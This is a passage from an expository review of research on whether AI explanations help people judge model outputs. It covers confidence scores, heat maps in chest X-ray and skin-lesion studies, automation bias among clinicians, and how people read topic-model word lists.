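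In principle, the bar chart contained the same information. The bars for and against a high income add up to the model's total, and a total near zero means the prediction is uncertain. Suppose marital status contributes +5 in two cases, and everything else adds up to −1 in one and −4.5 in the other. The totals are 4 and 0.5, so only the first prediction is fairly certain, but marital status has the longest bar in both charts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people without training in machine learning checked whether the main reason made sense instead of adding up the bars. Marital status is a sensible reason whether or not the prediction is certain. A heat map of a text makes the addition harder, because readers would have to estimate numbers from dozens of shades.

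Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed decisions by 242 people about loan applications and job candidates. Everyone saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw attribution scores for the case, and others saw rules or a summary of how the model works in general. For cases where the AI was right, the published coefficients imply these chances that a typical participant also decided correctly:

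| Explanation | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or general summary | 49% | 73% |
| Attribution scores for the case | 59% | 81% |

High confidence made a larger difference than the type of explanation. It multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, compared with 1.46 for attribution scores. Cau and Spano call confidence the strongest predictor of accuracy, but the table is weak evidence that showing it helps. Everyone saw the score when making decisions, so the high-confidence cases may have been easier for people too.

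When the AI is right, deciding correctly is the same as agreeing with it. To tell whether confidence improved calibration, we would also need to know how often people followed answers that were confident and wrong, which Cau and Spano do not report. In the loan task, confident predictions were wrong as often as right because the researchers had balanced the eight cases that way, so following the confidence score would not have helped anyone.

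When the model's answer was wrong and had low confidence, attribution scores seemed to make people who dislike effortful thinking copy the answer less often, and people who enjoy effortful thinking copy it more often. This finding rests on 133 decisions and a borderline result (*p* = 0.041). The percentages in the text are also hard to reconcile with the coefficients. For people who dislike effortful thinking, the text says copying fell from about 28% to 11%, while the coefficients for the hiring task imply a fall from 81% to 62%.

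The larger puzzle experiment did include a direct comparison with a heat map. Students who saw the probability of each option had the highest accuracy, at 60.5%. When the AI was wrong, they found the correct solution in 37.5% of cases, compared with 16.2% for students who saw written rationales. The differences in correcting errors were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), so probabilities may be better, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

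Students also left much of the information in the probabilities unused. Cohen and colleagues tried a simple rule on the students' answers: accept the AI's answer whenever its top option is well ahead of the next one, and otherwise keep the student's. This rule would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the students did. They devised the rule after the experiment and applied it to the same answers, so it still needs a test on new students.

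Confidence scores stop being useful when a model is confidently wrong. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions in words, along with answers from a newer language model that often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Students who saw these probabilities got 47.0% of the questions right, about the same as students who saw only the answers (48.5%). Students who read the model's written rationale got 72.5% right and corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for students who saw only the answers. Readers can check a written rationale against the question step by step, even when the model's confidence gives no sign of an error.

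## Heat maps on medical images: chest X-rays and skin lesions

If heat maps help anyone notice a model's mistakes, they should help doctors. Unlike most people judging hotel reviews, doctors know enough about their task to check a heat map. They know where in the chest pneumonia appears, so a map that marks the collarbone ought to make them suspicious. They also have more reason to be careful, because accepting a wrong "benign" can delay cancer treatment and rejecting a right one can lead to an unnecessary operation.

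A heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the network's prediction, and different diseases can appear in the same place. Cloudy patches at the base of both lungs may be pneumonia, which is an infection, or atelectasis, which is collapsed lung tissue. The same heat map would fit either diagnosis, so a doctor who agrees that the patches look abnormal could take it as support for whichever one the model predicted.

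### How well do heat maps locate a disease?

In a 2022 benchmark, researchers compared heat maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, with outlines radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays. The X-rays showed ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and tubes and other support devices.

A heat map has no edges, so the researchers first had to turn each one into a region. They used Otsu's method, which tries every cut-off and keeps the one that best separates the pixels into a bright group and a dim group. If the groups contain shares *w*₁ and *w*₂ of the pixels and have average scores *m*₁ and *m*₂, the method maximises

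*w*₁*w*₂(*m*₁ − *m*₂)²

For four pixels that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, a cut in the middle gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7² ≈ 0.12, while a cut between 0.1 and 0.2 gives about 0.05. The region would therefore contain the pixels that score 0.8 and 0.9. The researchers also tried cut-offs tuned to give the best overlap on other X-rays, but this did not significantly change the comparison with radiologists.

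Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how closely experts match each other. The researchers scored the heat maps and the second set of outlines against the reference. Overlap was again the shared area divided by the total area covered by either. The hit rate was how often a single point fell inside the reference outline. That point was the brightest pixel of a heat map or the point a radiologist considered most representative of the finding.

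Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but it still fell well short of the radiologists:

| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten findings | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Lung lesions, the largest gap | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Findings on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

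These are relative differences. For example, if radiologists had an average overlap of 0.50, a score 24% lower would be 0.38.

Grad-CAM performed worst on small findings and on long or irregular ones. When a disease appeared in several places, the map often marked one large area that covered them all. Grad-CAM could also miss things that the model detected well. For example, the model was very good at identifying X-rays that showed a support device, but the map's brightest pixel fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

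The benchmark does not show whether the scoring method or the network was at fault. If a network recognises a tube by its tip, a faithful map would cover only the tip. The radiologists' outlines were also an imperfect standard. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 128% higher than the radiologists'. Since overlap cannot exceed 1, the radiologists' overlap must have been below 0.44.

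Heat maps also tended to fit the outlines better when the model was more confident, although the correlation was weak (0.285). Doctors may therefore get the worst maps when the model is uncertain, which is when they most need help.

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested how practitioners use imperfect explanations. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays and judged whether an AI-suggested finding, such as pneumonia, was present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

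Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They believed each display came from a different AI, although the same network made all the suggestions. The system had learned to write explanations from real radiology reports, so its written explanations described details such as the location and severity of a finding.

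Three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation could rate highly for pointing to relevant signs even if the network had not used them, so the ratings did not measure faithfulness. The ratings also did not always match whether the suggestion was right. In one case the AI correctly suggested aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs) but gave a poor explanation. In another it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly.

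Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gave four combinations:

| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right suggestion | Confusing | Convincing |

The next table shows the main differences in the share of correct decisions, in percentage points. The explanation "matches" the suggestion in revealing and convincing cases, but not in misleading and confusing ones.

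| Cases | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All | Between any two displays | Not significant |
| Wrong suggestion | Text against heat map | −6.2 |
| Wrong suggestion | Text against both | −7.3 |
| Misleading | Text against no explanation | −10.1 |
| Confusing | Text against heat map | +6.6 |
| Confusing | Text against both | +5.7 |
| Explanation doesn't match | Heat map against no explanation | −4.9 |
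| Explanation doesn't match | Both against no explanation | −3.9 (*p* = 0.06) |
| Explanation matches | Both against no explanation | +6.3 |
| Explanation matches | Both against text | +7.1 |
| Explanation matches | Both against heat map | +4.5 |

Text made participants more willing to agree with the AI. With text alone, they accepted 67.3% of its suggestions, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. This helped them when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, and hurt them when the suggestion was wrong. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

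Adding a heat map to the text reduced this over-reliance. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the two kinds of evidence. For instance, someone who reads about a cloudy patch in the left lung can check whether the heat map marks it. Distrust of heat maps may also have played a part, because participants thought the AI with heat maps alone was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text alone. But distrust would make people reject right and wrong suggestions alike, so it can't easily explain why the combined display did best when the explanation matched the suggestion. In those cases, participants were right 76.5% of the time with text alone. The differences in the table imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with a heat map and 84% with both. (Another passage of the paper seems to put the gain over no explanation at 4.3 points instead of 6.3.)

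Participants therefore responded to the quality of the visual explanations. This helps only if poor explanations usually come with wrong suggestions, much as the benefit of an explanation in the mushroom experiment depended on whether its tone matched the truth. The radiologists did tend to give lower ratings to explanations for wrong suggestions. But the researchers selected the 80 cases to cover the range of explanation quality about evenly, so in a hospital, the quality of an explanation may match the correctness of the suggestion more or less often than it did here.

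Some of the differences were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the combined display still helped when explanation and suggestion matched. Participants also spent longer on each X-ray with both explanations, an average of 43.1 seconds compared with 36.0 seconds with none.

Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide to choosing a display. On average, they ranked text first, followed by the combined display, no explanation and the heat map alone, but text made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions than any other display did.

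### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

A heat map might work better as a warning if it is obviously wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed patients who had acute respiratory failure. They were given each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray, and made separate judgements about whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

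Each clinician saw two patients without an AI, then six with an AI's ratings for the three diseases. In three of these six cases, the ratings came from deliberately biased models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased models, these maps marked areas unrelated to the disease, such as bones whose low density reveals a patient's age.

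Without an AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, gives these changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat map did little to reduce the harm from biased models. If it had worked as a warning, it should have helped far more with biased models than with standard ones, but it helped by 2.2 points with biased models and 1.5 points with standard ones. Without heat maps, most of the harm from biased models came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

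Jabbour told *The Hospitalist* that her team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious faults and stop relying on the model. The clinicians may not have known how to interpret the colours. A clinician can see that a model for detecting pneumonia should not rely mainly on bones without identifying the bias behind it. Identifying the bias would require realising that bones reveal age and that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia.

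Heat map quality affected decisions in Kayser and colleagues' study but not in Jabbour and colleagues', possibly because participants in the first study paid more attention to the explanations. Kayser and colleagues asked them after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been, much as Nourani and colleagues had asked students to rate the boxes on cats and dogs. Their participants also judged one finding on one image, while Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had a whole case to consider and three ratings to compare. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways, including their participants' training.

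### Does experience protect doctors?

More experienced doctors should be better able to reject wrong advice, whether or not it comes with a heat map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a standard category after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

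| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were less affected by wrong suggestions than less experienced ones, but even they chose the correct category less than half the time after seeing one.

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On some scans, an AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

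Like heat maps, the marks showed readers where to look. An expert can inspect the marked vessel and decide it is harmless, while a category for a whole mammogram doesn't identify a particular spot to check. This could explain why the experts did better with the brain scans. But the study had only 30 readings from each level of experience, so it could have missed a smaller effect on the experts.

### What does the map add to the AI's answer?

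To find out whether a heat map helps, researchers need to compare it with the AI's answer alone. Many medical studies instead compare doctors without AI to doctors with both an AI and a heat map. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, for example, six intensive-care doctors looked for air around the lungs on each X-ray, recorded a diagnosis, then looked again with the AI's heat map. Any change in their diagnoses could come from the map, from learning what the AI had found, or from looking a second time.

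In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps, then read the same images with Grad-CAM heat maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors per 912 images to about 1, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, which could account for some of the gain in both speed and accuracy.

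The panel in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows a prediction, a confidence score and a Grad-CAM heat map together. The confidence score is |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the model's probability, so a probability of 0.75 appears as 50% confidence. A user could easily read this as a 50% chance that the prediction is right, and might then blame or credit the heat map for a decision that the number had caused.

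The better comparisons have found small or mixed effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that heat maps and other attribution displays were the most common kind of explanation, appearing in 37 studies, and that clinicians generally rated them well. But in one experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, an AI's prediction raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a SmoothGrad heat map raised it only to 88.5%. Of the decisions that participants changed because of the heat map, 31% became or remained wrong. If every change was between a right and a wrong answer, the net gain was 69 − 31 = 38 correct decisions per 100 changes, so a gain of 0.8 points would mean that the heat map changed only about 2% of all decisions.

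Kayser and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with conflicting results. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that visual explanations helped doctors who don't specialize in reading X-rays. Tang and colleagues (2023) found that maps showing the location of lung nodules did not improve performance.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends detecting over-reliance by recording clinicians' decisions before and after they see the AI's answer, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

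### Telling the public about a skin model's limits

Patients may also use such displays, for example in an app that checks moles. Most can't judge a lesion well enough to notice a wrong answer, so developers might try explaining the model's limits in advance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this approach on 418 people chosen to represent the UK population. They preregistered their hypotheses and plans before collecting the data.

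Each person saw 15 skin lesions. A fixed panel showed the model's estimate of how likely melanoma was and a reliability score for that prediction, both from 0 to 100. The reliability score was lower when the image was unlike the model's training images. The panel also showed an integrated-gradients heat map with an expert's outline of the lesion. For each case, people used sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was.

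The researchers varied only the introduction and the set of 15 cases. The published coefficients imply these average ratings, which combine trust and trustworthiness:

| Introduction | Average rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No example predictions | 66.8 |
| Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| One of each | 71.2 |
| One of each, and a warning | 73.1 |

The warning said that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction and the heat map. People who read it trusted the predictions significantly more than people who saw no examples. This is surprising, but a developer who admits a fault may seem more honest.

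However, the evidence that the warning had any effect is weak. The first and last groups differed both in whether they saw examples and in whether they read the warning. The last two groups differed only in the warning, and the 1.9-point gap between them was not significant (*p* = 0.42).

Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the model's actual performance. On average, the set of cases explained 30.6% of the variation in this distance for the combined rating, and the introduction explained another 3.2%. The researchers infer that people noticed differences in prediction quality, but the distance would depend on the cases even if nobody noticed any. If everyone always answered 70%, they would be 10 points off when 9 of the 15 predictions were right and 23 points off when 7 were. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in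 the ratings themselves, which suggests a much smaller response.

There was also no evidence that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. They also barely distinguished between the three ratings, which had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93.

Everyone saw a heat map, so the study can't show whether it helped. People only rated the model's predictions, so the study also can't show whether they would have followed them. The data might still show how people weigh a heat map against other evidence, because each set included cases with conflicting signals. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 and the heat map fitted the outline well, but the reliability score was only 11. Ventura and colleagues have published the data and suggest further analysis of these conflicts.

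### Adding names to the colours

Developers could also name what the model found. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used a model that first estimates whether a photograph shows each of 22 clinical features, such as "plaque" or "scale", and then predicts from these estimates alone whether the condition is malignant. Each estimate is therefore part of the calculation, unlike a name added afterwards.

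Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs. Some showed malignant melanoma and others seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can look similar. The model classified 70% of the photographs correctly. All participants saw the named features and could change any estimate with a slider, which immediately updated the model's answer. Half also saw heat maps.

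| | Named features | Named features and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Agreement with the model | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| Changes made with the sliders | 82 | 11 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to four more correct diagnoses in 60 decisions (49 instead of 45). It was not significant (*p* = 0.09), and one more skilled dermatologist in the second group could have produced it. Agreement with the model was almost the same in both groups.

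Furby and colleagues suggest that people with heat maps used the sliders less because they had already learned more about the model's estimates from the maps. But each group had only six people, and five of the 12 participants never moved a slider, so the difference may only reflect who was curious enough to experiment.

The sliders show how the model's diagnosis would change if a feature were different, which heat maps can't show. Of the 93 changes participants made, only 14 altered the diagnosis. A dermatologist who adds "scale" and sees the same diagnosis learns that it did not depend on that feature in this case. If dermatologists would expect the feature to matter, they have a specific reason to doubt the model, although they still need to work out whether the model or their expectation is wrong.

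## What people read from topic word lists, and whether it helps them judge a model

Dermatologists who work with named features such as "plaque" and "scale" already know what the names mean, but the user of a topic sees only an unnamed list of probable words and has to work out what they have in common. Most experiments on topics therefore test whether people can do that. There is much less evidence on whether it helps anyone judge a model's answers.

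### Finding the intruder

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised two tests of whether topics make sense to people. In the word-intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of a topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people can't reject it just because it is rare. Here is an item with a clear answer:

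dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow

Most people pick "apple", because the other words all name animals. If the six words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", people can only guess, which suggests that the topic has no theme they recognise.

A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who pick the real intruder. Eight online workers judged each topic. Random guessing would score about 0.17. One topic from a collection of newspaper articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own top words, so the topic scored at most 0.125.

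The topic-intrusion test checks whether topics fit a document. A person reads the title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three have the largest shares of the document, and the fourth is a random choice from those with low shares. The person picks the topic that doesn't belong. This item is invented, for an article headlined "City museum reopens after restoration":

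| Topic | Words the person sees | Share of the article (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| A | art, museum, gallery, exhibition, painting, artist, work, collection | 0.50 |
| B | building, house, room, floor, design, architect, wall, street | 0.20 |
| C | city, mayor, budget, council, tax, project, plan, official | 0.10 |
| D | game, team, season, player, coach, league, win, score | 0.01 |

Each person's score is the logarithm of the intruder's share minus the logarithm of the chosen topic's share. Someone who picks D scores 0, the best possible result in this example. Someone who picks C scores ln 0.01 − ln 0.10 = −2.3, and someone who picks A, the article's main topic, scores −3.9. If six people pick D and two pick C, the article's average score is about −0.58.

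Chang and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on the document. People and the topic model agreed about the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but disagreed about the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

### Better fit, less readable topics

Researchers had usually compared topic models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents. Chang and colleagues tested whether the models that predict better also have topics that people find easier to understand. They fitted three kinds of model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. The models were LDA, an older method called pLSI, and the correlated topic model (CTM), which can learn that some topics tend to occur together.

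One of their measures of fit ranks every word in the vocabulary by the model's predicted probability that it will appear in a new document, then averages the ranks of the words that do appear. A lower average is better. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the average rank was 852 for CTM, 930 for LDA and 945 for pLSI, out of about 15,000 words. CTM came first in five of the six comparisons.

CTM generally did worst in the human tests, and LDA usually did best at word intrusion. Within each kind of model, those that fit better tended to have lower model precision. People still found most of the topics meaningful, since average precision was roughly 0.65 to 0.80, far above chance.

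Chang and colleagues suggest that a model with more topics fits better because its topics are more specific, but that people find specific topics harder to recognise. They also note that some of CTM's low scores may reflect difficult test items rather than poor topics. CTM's topics are correlated, so an intruder may come from a closely related topic and fit the list rather well. Even so, a developer who chooses the number of topics by fit alone may produce lists that users find harder to read.

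### Can a program judge the lists?

Intrusion tests need many participants, so researchers often use an automatic coherence score. A common version counts how often the words of a topic occur near each other in a large reference collection, such as Wikipedia. For two words *a* and *b*, the score is

NPMI(*a*, *b*) = ln[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*))] / −ln *p*(*a*, *b*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of short stretches of text that contain *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both *a* and *b*. NPMI stands for normalised pointwise mutual information. Suppose "ski" and "snow" each occur in 1% of the stretches and occur together in 0.1%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01%. The top of the fraction is ln 10 = 2.3, the bottom is ln 1,000 = 6.9, and the score is 0.33. Scores range from −1 for words that never occur together to 1 for words that always do. A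 topic's coherence combines the scores of all its word pairs.

In *The Human Touch* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2017), ten people with no experience of topic models rated how clear the words of each topic were. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.28 with the topics' NPMI coherence, so coherence accounted for about 8% of the variation. The researchers apparently used all 173 individual ratings. Because people use rating scales differently, coherence would probably have matched each topic's average rating more closely. Coherence did identify the two topics that people consistently rated poorly, one of which began "people, time, make, years, long".

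Coherence was less useful among the better topics. In a second experiment, online workers edited topics to improve them. The topic with the highest coherence, 0.23, was about restaurants. One worker merged "restaurant" with "restaurants" and grouped the words about drinking. The worker rated the edited topic 5 out of 5 for clarity, while the original averaged 3.9, but the edits lowered coherence to 0.16. Only two of the nine people who edited this topic raised its coherence.

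Short texts seem to be even harder. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, compared two other coherence measures with the judgements of 39 reviewers. Neither correlated much with the reviewers' ratings, even their ratings of how well the top words fitted together. The measures also correlated poorly with each other.

### Random clusters that seemed to make sense

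Miller and Alexander also tested whether people could recognise a meaningless cluster. They divided 38,639 Twitter bios, the short descriptions users write of themselves, in four ways, with ten clusters each time. The first way used LDA, and the second used doc2vec, which learns from the collection itself how to represent texts as lists of numbers. The third used MiniLM, a small language model already trained on other text. The fourth assigned each bio to a cluster at random.

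Reviewers saw each cluster's top ten words and 20 of its bios. They gave the cluster a name, or wrote "None" if they couldn't, and rated how confident they were that the name fitted the whole cluster. They also rated how well the words fitted together.

The reviewers rated the words of random clusters as highly coherent, and coherence ratings differed little between the four methods. These ratings poorly predicted how confident reviewers were in the names they gave the clusters. They were most confident about the MiniLM clusters, followed by the LDA clusters. They were less confident about the doc2vec clusters than the random ones, perhaps because doc2vec had used properties that readers seldom notice, such as how rare the words in a bio were.

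The reviewers had some basis for the patterns they saw. All the bios came from people who had recently mentioned Donald Trump, so politics was a real theme of the whole collection. A large random cluster has much the same common words as the collection, and those words fit together. But they don't distinguish one random cluster from another, and a reviewer can't tell this from a single list.

A panel that explains a classifier could mislead people in the same way if most of its words appear in every list, as "room" does in the hotel-review topics. To check for this, Miller and Alexander counted the words that were much more common in a cluster than in the whole collection. Random clusters had almost none, while MiniLM clusters had many.

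One MiniLM cluster had many distinctive words, but most reviewers could not name it. ChatGPT recognised it as a group of general self-descriptions. Miller and Alexander suspect that the reviewers were looking for political positions and overlooked other similarities.

They recommend adding random clusters to any such study, because ratings of real clusters can look impressive until one sees what random clusters get.

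### Who is Mr. Jan?

People can also describe a topic confidently but wrongly. In their interviews, Lee and colleagues showed the ten participants 20 topics from *New York Times* articles published in January 2007. Each topic appeared as 20 words, with the more probable words first and in larger type. Participants described the topic from these words, then opened the articles associated with it.

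| Some words in the list | What participants first thought | What the topic covered |
|---|---|---|
| art, museum, street, mr, jan | Three people thought it was about a "Mr. Jan" | Art, with "jan" short for January |
| film, book, mr, movie, books | One person thought of new films, another of best-selling books | Films and books |
| city, building, street, house | One person was unsure | Home sales |
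| game, season, team, football, giants | Two people were surprised to find baseball and basketball | Several sports |

Some mistakes came from reading neighbouring words as phrases. This worked for "court" and "case", but the list is ordered by probability, so two neighbouring words may never have appeared next to each other in an article.

Participants rated the clarity of the words 7.8 out of 10 on average, so a list can seem clear and still mislead. The researchers did not count how many descriptions were wrong. Several participants revised their interpretation after reading the articles, which is a good reason to let users open examples from the display.

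Misreading the sports topic could affect how someone judges a model. Suppose a classifier uses that topic to send articles to a newspaper's sports desk. A user who thinks the topic is only about football would expect the classifier to miss a basketball report, and might wrongly distrust it when it sends the report to the sports desk.

In the second experiment, 90 online workers each edited three topics. They could add, remove, merge or reorder words, split a topic, or remove articles from it. They removed words from over 90% of the topics, about six each time, and their average clarity rating rose from 3.6 to 4.4 out of 5. The workers rated their own edits, with a $10 bonus for the best improvement, so they had reasons to rate generously.

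The edits changed only the display, because the researchers wanted to learn what users would ask for before building it. If the topics had explained a predictive model, many of these edits would have made the explanation less faithful. Some workers replaced "ford" and "toyota" with "manufacturers", a word the topic model might not associate with the topic. In the interviews, two people wanted to remove the football words to make the sports topic more general, and another suggested adding "destroy" to make it more intense. The word "football" would still raise the topic's share of an article after being deleted from the list.

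### Choosing which words to show

A designer can also make a list easier to read by choosing its words differently. The usual list shows the most probable words, but some of those are common in many topics and say little about any of them. In Alokaili, Aletras and Stevenson (2019), *Re-Ranking Words to Improve Interpretability of Automatically Generated Topics*, the researchers compared this list with three alternatives. If φ is a word's probability in the topic, the alternatives rank words by these scores:

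- **Relative ranking:** φ divided by the sum of the word's probabilities in all topics.
- **Topic-weighted ranking:** φ × log(φ / *g*), where *g* is the geometric mean of the word's probabilities in all topics.
- **Document-weighted ranking:** φ × log(*D* / *D*ᵥ), where *D* is the number of documents and *D*ᵥ is the number that contain the word.

Suppose that in a topic about space, "years" has a probability of 0.010 and "shuttle" has 0.006. The usual list, ordered by probability, puts "years" first. But "years" is common in every topic, with a geometric mean probability of 0.008 across topics, while the mean for "shuttle" is 0.00001. Topic-weighted ranking scores "years" at 0.010 × ln 1.25 = 0.002 and "shuttle" at 0.006 × ln 600 = 0.038, which puts "shuttle" first.

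Relative ranking ignores how common a word is within the topic. A surname that occurs in a single article can get almost the highest possible score because it hardly occurs in any other topic.

To test the lists, the researchers showed online workers a news article and six topics and asked which topic fitted the article best. The correct answer was the topic that LDA assigned the largest share of the article. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

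| Ranking | First five words of the space topic | Correct with 5 words | Correct with 10 words | Correct with 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | space, museum, years, history, science | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| Relative | pincus, abrams, downey, gettysburg, particles | 55% | 48% | 64% |
| Topic-weighted | museum, space, earth, shuttle, pincus | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Document-weighted | museum, space, pincus, science, earth | 73% | 70% | 72% |

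Each percentage comes from 240 answers about 48 articles, so differences of a few points could be chance. With ten words, relative ranking was clearly worse than the others. The two weighted rankings beat the usual list at every length. Five words chosen by document weighting did at least as well as the 20 most probable words, so choosing better words helped at least as much as showing more of them.

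This is a kind of output prediction task, applied to a topic model. People were wrong about a quarter of the time even with the best list, and the task was easier than most real cases because the correct topic made up at least 60% of each article and each wrong one less than 30%. When Alokaili and colleagues tried articles with a less dominant topic, they found the task too difficult. The workers had also passed a quiz, so ordinary users might do worse.

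NPMI coherence matched people's accuracy better than it had matched individual ratings. For lists of 10 or 20 words, the four rankings came in the same order by coherence as by accuracy. But when the usual list grew from 5 words to 20, coherence fell from 0.092 to 0.050 while accuracy rose slightly. A developer can therefore use coherence to compare lists of equal length across many topics, but not to choose their length.

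### Sorting documents by topic

These studies measure how well people understand topics. *Scalable and interpretable data representation for high-dimensional, complex data* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2015) tests whether topics help people with a task. In the experiment, 24 engineers compared newsgroup posts about sports, politics, medicine and computers. Each question showed two, eight, 16 or 32 posts, and the engineers had to say whether all the posts belonged to the same category.

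The engineers saw the posts as full text, as lists of each post's ten most distinctive words, and as four numbers per post. The numbers appeared in a table or as coloured bars, with ten keywords to explain each one. They were either shares of four LDA topics or the output of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data that can produce negative numbers.

People generally answered more questions correctly with LDA topics than with PCA, though the difference was clearly significant only for the larger sets of posts. They were also faster and more confident with topics. Their accuracy with topics did not differ significantly from their accuracy with the full text, but they answered on average 4.5 times as fast with the bars and 2.8 times as fast with the table. Each engineer answered only one question for each form and number of posts, so the study could have missed a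 modest difference in accuracy between topics and the full text.

The task also suited the topics unusually well. There were four topics and four categories, and the researchers had chosen the categories because a classifier could separate them easily. If each topic corresponded to one category, an engineer could answer by checking whether the bars had the same dominant colour, without reading the keywords. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people could succeed this way even if the topics meant nothing to them. In a questionnaire, 83% said they had paid attention to the keywords, but the experiment did not test what they understood from the keywords.

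Kim and colleagues had a more ambitious aim, which was to help developers use topics to judge a model's answers. Their sample report draws every document as a pie chart of its topics and puts a red box around the documents that a classifier got wrong. If a misclassified document has the same mix of topics as the class the classifier chose, the developer might suspect that the human label is wrong instead. However, the engineers in the experiment never saw a classifier's answers, so the study didn't test whether this works.

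### Petroleum engineers among the biologists

In one well-documented case, a display exposed faults in a topic model. *Interpretation and Trust* (Chuang, Ramage and colleagues, 2012) describes the Stanford Dissertation Browser, which lets people explore over 9,000 doctoral theses by how similar their subjects are. One of its views was a map of university departments, with similar departments close together.

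A flat map can't preserve the distances between dozens of departments at once, so the program that drew the 2005 map in *Designing Visual Text Analysis Methods to Support Sensemaking and Modeling* (Chuang, 2013) distorted some of them. The map placed Petroleum Engineering beside Neurobiology, Medicine and Biology, and a user might have guessed that these departments were working together. The paper also shows a second view that draws only the distances from Petroleum Engineering, without distortion, and the connection to biology disappears in that view.

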